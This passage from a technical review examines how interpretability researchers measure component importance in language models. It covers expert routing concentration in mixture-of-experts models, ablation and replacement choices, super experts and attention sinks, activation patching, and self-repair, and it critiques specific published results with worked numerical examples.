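They gave three models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain, they averaged the router's weight on each expert and called this average the Expert Contribution Index. They ranked the experts by this index and kept those in the top k in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine. They then dropped any candidate if another had both a higher average rank and less variation in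 rank. This last step tends to produce a short list, so the committees are small partly because of the method.

The domains shared most of their top experts, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. This index divides the number of experts on both domains' lists by the number on either list, so two lists of eight have an index of 0.78 if they share seven experts and 1 if they share all eight. The table compares the other main results with the earlier benchmark of a router that always selects the same k experts and weights them equally.

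| | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts selected per token | 8 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 8 of 128 |
| Overall Gini | 0.8957 | 0.9207 | 0.9465 |
| Gini with k equal experts (1 − k/E) | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.9375 |
| Largest committee share of weight | 44.0% (3 experts) | 70.5% (4 experts) | 67.0% (5 experts) |
| Share of that many equal experts | 37.5% | 66.7% | 62.5% |

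All three Gini coefficients are only slightly above the benchmark, which rises with the number of experts. Qwen3 has the most experts and the highest Gini, but it exceeds the benchmark by the smallest margin. Its Gini is therefore weak evidence for the suggestion Wang and colleagues draw from it, that larger pools of experts make a few experts more dominant.

The committee shares also point to a stable group of roughly k experts with fairly similar weights, rather than one dominant expert. Committees of two to five experts in the main results hold up to 70.5% of the weight, but any four of six equally weighted experts would hold 66.7%. Among the single-member committees in the full tables, the highest share is 23.6%.

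The group's stability may depend on the token position at which the researchers recorded the routing. They used the last token of each prompt unless otherwise specified, and the appendices give no other position for the Gini results. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If these did too, the router was processing the same token at the same stage of the task each time, so similar choices across subjects would be unsurprising. The balancing loss would do little to prevent this because it applies to the average over all tokens.

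Usage looks much less concentrated when measured over whole texts. Bar Joseph and colleagues measured the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B over all the content tokens in their texts and found usage entropies equivalent to 32 to 45 equally used experts in most layers. A list of 128 shares with a Gini of 0.9465 can't have an entropy above about 3.2 bits, equivalent to nine equally used experts, so the two results can't describe the same pattern of usage. The choice of tokens is the most obvious explanation for such a large gap, though the studies also differ in their texts and in whether they used weights or counts.

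Wang and colleagues also ran a test on C4, a collection of web text, to check whether the committees depended on the multiple-choice format. They used 1,000 passages in ten languages, cut off at 512 tokens, and grouped the languages into four domains. They tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with the same settings as before, and reported committees for 14 layers but no Gini coefficients. The committees again had one to four members, which held between 12.4% and 66.3% of the weight. Their average share was 33%, compared with 43% for the same layers on MMLU.

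Most committee members changed between MMLU and C4. Only eight of the 28 experts on the C4 committees were also on the same layer's MMLU committee, and six of the 14 layers had no member in common. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts do rank highly on both kinds of text. But a core that served every domain should have kept most of its members. In OLMoE, committee membership was also sensitive to k, the number of experts selected. Reducing k from 8 to 6 kept 39% of the original members, and reducing it to 4 kept 17%.

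Some published values of the index also conflict with its definition. Wang and colleagues define it as an average of weights that sum to 1 across all the experts in a layer, but an appendix lists four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with values from 0.78 to 0.88, which add up to 3.3. These values would be possible if they were usage frequencies, which sum to 6 in this model. The published shares may reflect how often the router selected each expert more than how heavily it weighted them.

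Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter for DeepSeek-V2-Lite's answers by suppressing the router's weights on one layer's committee, rescaling the remaining weights and running MMLU again. The proportion of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.19 across the full set of 11 layers. In the three layers they highlight, it fell to 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03. In most cases, the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3% without masking.

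Masking clearly damaged the model, and not only by removing knowledge. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, whereas guessing among four options would get about 25% right. Masking probably disrupted the model's ability to produce an answer in the expected form.

The damage also didn't increase with the committees' share of the weight. Masking four experts with 66% of the weight in layer 3 left 17% of answers correct, while masking one expert with 22% in layer 21 left only 5%. Masking committees in later layers generally did more harm, regardless of their share of the weight.

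Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare these results with masking random experts, or with masking experts outside the committee that are used as often as its members. The second comparison is more important because most experts in a layer are idle on any given token, so masking a few at random would often change nothing and make any committee look essential. If masking equally used experts from outside the committee did as much harm, committee membership would explain none of the damage.

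## What changes when a component is removed

Ablation importance is the change in a stated outcome when a researcher removes a component and runs the rest of the network as before. If the outcome is accuracy, the importance is the accuracy lost. Studies of language models often use the loss instead, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity, another common outcome, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

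The outcome can also be any change in behaviour. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures how much the altered network's predictions differ from the intact network's, so a removal that corrects a mistake still counts as an effect.

In the four-module example, removing a module means setting its strength to 0 in the formula for the answer score, 7a + 45d + 48·min(1, b + c).

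| Module removed | Usage share | Score left | Score lost | Share of the summed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 93 | 7 | 13% |
| B | 20% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 9% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 1% | 55 | 45 | 87% |

Module D dominates by this measure, although it runs on only one token in 100 and module A is used most. The Gini coefficient is 0.68 for the losses and 0.545 for usage.

The four losses add up to only 52 of the 100 points. The other 48 come from B and C. Removing either one alone loses nothing because the other backs it up, but removing both would lose 48 points, more than removing D. Self-repair can also hide the importance of components in real networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single removals to look for backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model. The resulting rankings had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and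 1 is perfect.

### What to put in the component's place

A component's output is one term in the sum that later layers take as input, so removing the component means choosing another value for that term. Leaving the term out sets it to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the rest of the network. Researchers therefore also use the component's mean output over a dataset, its output on another input drawn at random (called resampling), or a constant optimised to do the least harm.

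A hypothetical component shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose it outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the loss rises by the square of the error in its output.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component contributed nothing at all? | 101 |
| Dataset mean (10) | What does the variation around its usual output contribute? | 1 |
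| Output on a random other input | What if it responded to the wrong input? | 2 |
| Optimised constant (10 here) | How well can the rest of the network do without its information about the input? | 1 |

Nearly all the damage from zero ablation comes from losing a steady value of about 10, which carries no information about the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads: zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The mean is also the best constant replacement in this invented example, but the two can differ in a real network because later layers are nonlinear.

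Li and Janson argue for the optimised constant by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so all of them delete the same information. The loss from a random replacement is an average over possible constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any loss above that minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

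They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, which had to supply "John" at the end of sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives the apple to someone. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss with the optimised constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 18% of the loss with resampling and 33% of the loss with the mean. If their argument is right, most of what the older methods measured in this task was spoofing.

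The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one produced by a replacement designed for this task, the component's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the optimised constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.59 for zero.

Optimising the constant takes more computation because each component needs its own search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each search from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The method also can't measure the importance of a component that writes the same value on every input. The best constant reproduces that value exactly, so the component scores zero even if the network would do badly without it.

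The replacement value matters even more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others to test whether those few are sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran both tests on one model. When it removed the chosen components, replacing them with zero, the mean or resampled values gave results within seven points of each other. When it kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Zero made the kept components look more sufficient because it also deleted components that worked against the prediction.

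### Removing an expert from an MoE layer

When the router selects an expert that has been removed, the layer can leave a gap, rescale the remaining gate weights, or run the expert with the next-highest score. The table uses an example router from *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026). The router assigns four experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the layer runs the top two. Expert 1 is then removed.

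| What the layer does | Weight on expert 2 | Weight on expert 3 | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact layer (expert 1 has 0.40) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Leaves a gap | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Leaves a gap and rescales to the old total | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Runs the next expert at its original weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Runs the next expert and rescales | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Leaving a gap where the expert was tests what its output adds to the layer. Running the next expert in its place tests how replaceable it is, which is closer to what an engineer needs to know before deleting it. Rescaling also amplifies the other experts, so it mixes the effect of losing one expert with the effect of changing the rest. Another option is to keep the expert's gate weight but replace its output with its mean output, as in ordinary mean ablation.

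Ali and colleagues kept the set of removed experts the same and changed only what the layer did without them. They removed half the experts in every layer and measured average accuracy over nine tasks. With a set chosen by REAP, a published scoring method, running the next experts at their original weights gave 49.00% on OLMoE and 60.46% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Rescaling the weights lowered these figures by 1.88 and 3.88 points. With a set chosen by another method, MoNE, rescaling lowered accuracy by 3.39 and 4.67 points.

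Training appears to explain this result. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with gate weights that don't sum to 1, and rescaling makes the remaining experts' weights larger than they were during training. Ali and colleagues also tested Granite and Moonlight, which rescale the selected weights during training. Rescaling had the opposite effect on these models, raising accuracy by 2.08 and 1.68 points.

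Whether the weights are rescaled can change which experts look replaceable. On OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, running the next experts with rescaled weights did worse than filling the gaps with mean outputs at all three levels of pruning. Running them with the original weights did better than mean outputs at every level, though one of the six differences was too small to be conclusive. In the Standing Committee experiment, Wang and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so some of the damage they saw may have come from the rescaling.

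Replacing a missing expert with another expert can work worse than replacing it with a constant. OLMoE scored 45.43% when Ali and colleagues gave each missing expert's place and full gate weight to the surviving expert with the most similar parameters, compared with 49.09% when they used mean outputs as constants. Spoofing would explain this, since the substitute expert's output is specific but misleading.

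The text used to score the experts also affects which ones would be removed. Ali and colleagues scored experts on two separate samples of about four million tokens from the same source and compared the half that each criterion would remove. The two halves shared 97–98% of their experts for criteria that average over the tokens an expert receives, such as its mean output length, and 89–96% for criteria that also depend on how often an expert is used. Two random halves would share 50% on average.

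Stable lists were not always good. Mean output length gave almost the same list for OLMoE on both samples, but the model pruned with it scored 3.5 points lower than the model pruned with MoNE's list. Small changes in a list can also matter. One criterion kept 92% of its OLMoE list between samples, but accuracy changed from 53.08% to 51.13%, about as much as the drop from rescaling on REAP's list. A difference of a point or two between criteria therefore means little if it comes from a single sample.

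### Super experts

Removing a single expert usually has little effect. Even when Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in a single OLMoE layer, the average loss rose by less than 0.1 in five of the six layers they tested. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, first released in July 2025, found a few experts whose removal has a much larger effect.

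The study identifies these super experts by the size of their outputs. It runs a model on sample text and records the largest absolute value that each expert's final matrix produces. A super expert's value must exceed both the 99.5th percentile of these values across the model and one tenth of the highest value. The expert must also be in a layer where massive activations form. These are values in the residual stream thousands of times larger than typical ones.

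In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts qualify as super experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, and the next-highest in the model is 63.5. The same three appeared with English, Chinese, mathematical, legal and medical text, with computer code, and in four versions of the model from different stages of training. The boundary is less clear in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with ten super experts. Its tenth-highest output is 67, just above the cutoff of 61.6, and the study's checks with looser cutoffs did not include this model.

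To measure how important the super experts are, the researchers skipped them whenever the router selected them, without substituting other experts. As controls, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts, either from anywhere in the model or from the same layers as the super experts.

| Model | Super experts removed | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them | Accuracy, same-layer control | Perplexity, intact and without them |
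|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 | 8.70, 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.18 | 6.31, 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 | 3.84, 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.51 | 3.33, 5.18 |

Accuracy is the average over nine standard tests for the first three models and over five harder reasoning and coding tests for DeepSeek-R1. Removing random experts from anywhere in Qwen3 gave an accuracy of 70.36 and a perplexity of 8.71, so neither control visibly harmed the model.

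The measured effect depended heavily on the test. On reasoning and coding tests, the same three removals lowered Qwen3's score from 69.37 to 4.02. On mathematics problems, both reasoning models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, even though the model failed in this way. One likely reason is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of human-written text, while in a long answer the model builds on its own errors.

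Large outputs alone do not explain the damage from removing super experts, because removing experts with extreme outputs in the last layers left perplexity almost unchanged. But the study, like the Standing Committee experiment, has no control matched for how often an expert runs. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, where five of the ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token. The model has one shared expert for every 256 routed ones, so ten random removals would almost never include one. The model's collapse after its super experts are removed may therefore partly reflect the loss of shared experts in general.

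Ali and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite and found the same two super experts. When they removed both and let the router run the next expert at its original weight, average accuracy fell by 8.86 points compared with removing two other experts from the same layers. That drop is larger than the 5.96 points from removing half of all the routed experts using MoNE's list. Removing just one of the two super experts, expert 54 in layer 3, lowered accuracy by 5.17 points, though it is in the less-used half of its layer.

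The two studies share enough tests to compare leaving a gap where an expert was removed with substituting the next expert. On five common-sense and reading tests, the average score fell by 15.5 points with a gap and 14.7 with a substitute, so the substitute barely helped. On MMLU, the score fell by 13.3 points with a gap and 2.5 with a substitute. The intact model scored almost the same in both studies, so the comparison is fairly safe.

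Not every MoE model has super experts. Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE or Moonlight. A version of the test adjusted for OLMoE's smaller activations identified one candidate, but removing it lowered performance by only 0.17 points, which is within the margin of error.

### From the first token to attention sinks

The Super Experts study traces the damage through a chain of steps, using Qwen3 as the main example.

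1. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text. On other tokens, it spreads its scores much more evenly.
2. Inside each super expert, a very large weight in the final matrix turns the first token's vector into an output with an extreme value. In all three experts, this value is in the same dimension of the residual stream.
3. The layers add these outputs to the stream one after another, producing a massive activation at the first position. It persists through nearly all the later layers.
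4. Each later attention stage first divides the vector by its overall size. The massive activation makes that size enormous, so the keys and values that attention heads compute for the first token are short vectors. The key still points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so it attracts a large share of their attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Earlier work on dense models suggests that a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the stream when there is nothing useful to copy. The head's attention weights must still sum to 1, but it can place most of the weight on the sink, a token with a short value vector. Without a sink, that weight has to go to other tokens, and the head copies information that later layers don't need.

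Experiments support the links between the experts, the massive activations and the sinks. Removing all three super experts from Qwen3 eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90% or more across the layers. When the researchers removed only one extreme weight from each super expert, the model again produced repetitive text. The evidence for the details of step 4 is less direct, since the measurements of short keys and values come from Llama-2-7B, a dense model.

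The claim that missing attention sinks cause the wrong answers is an inference, because removing an expert also removes whatever it does for other tokens. A stronger test would remove the super experts, restore the massive activation by hand and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Removing a shared expert

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced the design behind DeepSeek's later models, reported an early test of removing a shared expert. The test model had two billion parameters, with one shared expert and 63 routed experts, seven of which ran on each token. The researchers disabled the shared expert and ran an eighth routed expert in its place to keep computation the same. Loss on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. A dense model with a tenth as many parameters had a lower loss than the altered model, at 2.060.

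The DeepSeekMoE paper concludes that the shared expert holds basic knowledge that the routed experts cannot replace. The result shows that this trained network relied heavily on the shared expert. But the routed experts were trained alongside it and never had to perform its function, so their failure to replace it doesn't show that a network needs a shared expert to hold that knowledge.

A trained model can depend on a component that a differently trained model does just as well without. In *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without shared experts. In a model with two shared and 64 routed experts, they set each expert's output to zero in turn, after 20%, 50% and 100% of training. At all three points, removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one. But when they trained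 models that ran ten experts per token instead of six, the advantage of having shared experts shrank or disappeared.

Some of the gap between shared and routed experts comes from how often they run. In that model, six of the 64 routed experts run on each token, so a shared expert runs about 11 times as often as the average routed one. Even if both helped equally each time they ran, removing the shared expert would reduce performance about 11 times as much. Dividing the performance drop from removing each expert by the number of tokens it processed would correct for this.

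Shared experts also supply much of the layer's output on each token, so usage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues sampled different sets of routed experts for the same token and measured how much the layer's output varied. Relative to its size, the output varied about a tenth as much in the model with shared experts. Replacing the router's choices with random ones also did much less harm in that model's early and middle layers.

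### Necessary components and directing components

Removing a component can make a network's output worse whether the component determines that output or is only necessary for it, so removal can't distinguish the two roles. For example, a computer displays nothing without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't determine what is on the screen. *Thinking Sparks!* therefore treats a large drop after zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the component.

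Super experts look much more like a power supply, at least in their work on the first token. In these models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first position holds no information about the rest of the text. The super experts therefore write the same thing there for any two prompts that begin with the same token, even if one asks about law and the other about algebra.

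If this is right, replacing a super expert's output at the first position with its usual value there should leave the model almost unharmed. Replacing it with the mean over all tokens would not be a fair test, because thousands of ordinary tokens would dilute the extreme value. The Super Experts study did not try a constant replacement, so this remains a prediction. Measured by zero ablation, super experts have enormous influence on whether the model can produce a usable answer, but there is little evidence that they influence which answer it gives.

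The Super Experts study proposes one more specific role, helping the model recognise where a text should end. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small dense model, the features most tied to similar extreme weights were active on the marker that ends a text. This would fit the endless repetition after removal. However, the evidence comes from a different kind of model, and a network with badly disrupted attention might repeat itself anyway.

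Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, propose a way to measure the difference. They replace a component's output with its output on another prompt, then with zero, and compare the effects on the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one:

contrast = (average squared change after the swap − average squared change after zeroing) / (2 × variance of the preference across prompts).

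A positive contrast means that swapping in the component's output from another prompt does more harm than zeroing it, which suggests that the component passes on prompt-specific information. A negative contrast suggests that the network mainly depends on the component being present. For a super expert, swapping the first-position output between prompts with the same first token would change nothing, while zeroing it would do severe damage, so its contrast there should be strongly negative.

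Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the first MLP block of GPT-2 small. When the model completed factual statements, swapping the block's output had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it. Zero ablation ranked the block ninth of the model's 24 attention and MLP stages, while the new method ranked it first. A contrast describes a component's role for one task and one choice of replacement prompts, so the block could have a different role with other tasks or prompts.

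Damage limited to one kind of output is another sign that a component affects the content of the output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking one expert on prompts about time lowered the probability of time-related outputs by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. Blocking up to 99 neighbouring experts as well made almost no further difference. A similar test on geographic prompts gave a fall of 23.2%. Blocking two other experts, one identified with numbers and the other with discourse, had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

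## Swapping activations, and components that back each other up

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, then measures how the output changes. With a well-chosen pair of prompts, patching can isolate one kind of information, whereas ablation removes everything the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure using a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

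1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers recompute, then compare the scores of "Rome" and "Paris".
5. Repeat for each component of interest.

If the patch moves the answer towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching a component that only signals that the answer should be a place changes nothing, even if the model depends on it, because the component does the same thing on both prompts. If the second prompt were instead an Italian version of the first, patching would identify components that track the language. This measure can therefore only show that a component dominates the model's response to a particular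 difference between two prompts.

### Corrupting and restoring

Researchers can copy activations in either direction between a clean run, whose prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run, whose prompt does not. Corrupting a component means copying its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the normal activation to keep the behaviour. Restoring a component means copying its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and warn that the two often give different results.

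In the four-module example, suppose the corrupted prompt silences every module, so the answer score is 0. Corrupting one module in the clean run then has the same effect as removing it, so module B's measured effect is again 0. But restoring B alone in the corrupted run raises the answer score from 0 to 48. The table also covers a variant in which the last term of the formula is 48·min(b, c), so the 48 points require both modules.

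| Module | Lost when corrupted | Gained when restored | Variant: lost when corrupted | Variant: gained when restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| D's share of the column | 87% | 30% | 30% | 87% |

In the original example, D dominates when the researcher corrupts modules one at a time. When the researcher restores them one at a time, B and C both rank above D and no module dominates. In the variant, each method gives the result that the other gave in the original.

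The original B and C form an OR, since either is enough, and the variant turns them into an AND. Corrupting one component at a time misses an OR, while restoring one at a time misses an AND. Components whose contributions simply add, like A and D, get the same score from both tests, so a gap between a component's two scores is a sign that it interacts with others.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this gap to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by corrupting, OR if they found it only by restoring, and additive if they found it both ways. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing a single OR connection had little effect. For additive connections,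 removing two did much more damage than removing one.

In the task with Mary and John from the previous section, the OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The sorting is reliable only when the two searches keep a similar number of connections. Otherwise, it mislabels some additive connections.

Restoring is also biased towards late components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either component breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output, so restoring it attributes the effect of both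 components to the neuron.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A component can change the answer through its own term in the residual stream or by changing what later components add. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects that separate these routes. Write z for the component's normal activation, z′ for its replacement, and m for the normal activations of all the other components. After the replacement, the later components recompute, which changes m to m′. If y is the output, then

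total effect = y(z′, m′) − y(z, m)

direct effect = y(z′, m) − y(z, m)

indirect effect = y(z, m′) − y(z, m).

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. To measure its direct effect, a researcher freezes every other component. In a transformer, if the researcher also freezes the final rescaling step, the direct effect is how much the component's output vector raises or lowers the answer token's score.

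Suppose an early component adds 10 points to the right answer, and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the early one adds. Removing the early component has a direct effect of −10, an indirect effect of +7 and a total effect of −3. Someone who measured only the total effect would conclude that the early component adds 3 points.

In other cases, the direct effect captures none of a component's total effect. Only attention heads move information between positions, so a component that runs at an earlier position than the answer can't affect the answer directly. All 45 points of module D's effect are indirect, so a ranking by direct effect would put it last.

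The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only if the components' contributions to the output are additive. If the output were the product of a component and a later copy of it, changing the component from 1 to 0 would have direct, indirect and total effects of −1 each. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that this problem affects activation patching in general, because the effect that patching assigns to one component includes interaction terms that depend on the state of the others. In GPT-2 small, these terms make some components look more important than they are and hide others completely.

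In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching, which changes what one component passes to a chosen target and leaves its other routes unchanged. They used it to find the attention heads that act directly on the answer in the Mary and John task. Their definition of "direct" allows the signal to pass through MLPs, so it is looser than the one above.

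### Tracing a fact to one expert

Patching a whole MoE layer shows whether the layer matters for an answer, but the patch combines the outputs of several experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the patch's effect comes from one expert or from the group.

They used short factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the margin, the score of the true answer (Virginia) minus that of a false one (Milan). To corrupt a run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. They then restored one layer's output at the last position and recorded how much of the margin this recovered. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to test the choice.

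To restore a single expert, they calculated its contribution to the layer's output in the clean run and in the corrupted run, then added the difference to the corrupted run. They kept the router's selections and weights fixed. As a control, they did the same with other experts the router had selected in that layer.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Margin restored by the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
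| Margin restored by the chosen expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Margin restored by the control experts | 0.06 | 0.27 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 61%. This is right at the cutoff for dominance, and only within one layer. The figure is also an average, and results varied a lot between prompts. Lu and colleagues could rank the active experts on 115 prompts. Expert 69 came first on 53 of them, so another expert restored more on most prompts.

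Expert 69 contributed information about the specific fact. When they inserted its contribution from a different fact, the margin fell by 0.03 instead of rising by 0.46. One would expect the opposite from the super experts at the first token, whose output should be the same for very different prompts. Part of expert 69's advantage came from the size of its output. It restored 0.46 more than the active expert closest to it in gate weight, but only 0.19 more after they scaled the two vectors to the same length. Restoring expert 69's contribution never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

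In Mixtral, which selects two experts per token, the chosen expert restored less than the other active one. The pair the router selected restored 0.30 more than random pairs, so here the pair was a better unit than the single expert.

Lu and colleagues restored experts in corrupted runs but did not corrupt them in clean ones. Their results therefore don't show whether Qwen3 needs expert 69, since other experts or later layers might make up for its loss. They also patched only the last position, so they missed anything an expert does at earlier tokens.

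### Self-repair after a removal

An early sign that networks can compensate for removed components came from the Mary and John task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found three attention heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, that copy the right name into the answer. When they removed all three together, the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, now had the largest direct effects on the answer. The researchers suggested dropout as the cause. This training method switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

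McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's output, one layer at a time, with its output on other prompts, and compared the later layers' direct effects before and after.

For most layers and prompts, removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though the removal could also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Two changes in later layers reduced the total effect. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The two changes were strongest for the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout,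 so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

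If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Removing a head sometimes even raised the score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and identified two contributors.

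The first is the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to raise the rest by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide.

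The second contributor is a small set of neurons that normally subtract part of what the head adds. When the head is gone, they subtract less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron's self-repair made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

### Ablations as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair is mostly something the network was already doing before the ablation. They vary a component's signal gradually to see how the rest of the network responds, whereas an ordinary ablation compares the network only with and without the component.

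In their task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. The margin is the average score of the words for the right verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong verdict. They tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters and kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly.

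In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that supports the right verdict on both kinds of statement. They then replaced the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement and measured how much the margin fell.

| Model | Neurons in the core | Margin, intact | Margin, core swapped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
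| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

Each margin in the table is the sum of the results for true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the core accounts for more than half of the total effect. In Llama, this would mean that one neuron among hundreds of thousands dominates the verdict.

The conclusion depends on the total with which the core's effect is compared. A swap reverses the core's signal as well as removing it. If every component received its activation from the partner statement, the model would give the partner's verdict, and Llama's margin would go from 7.78 to −7.78, a swing of 15.56 points. The neuron accounts for 4.11 of those points, or 26%. For the other three models, the figure is 27% or 28%. This is still a large share for one or two neurons, but it is well under half.

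To describe partial changes, Ahmad and colleagues define a dose, λ. If m is the midpoint between the core neuron's activations on the two statements, Δ is the partner's activation minus the normal one, and v is the value they set, then

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, and a dose of −1 is a full swap. A dose of 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

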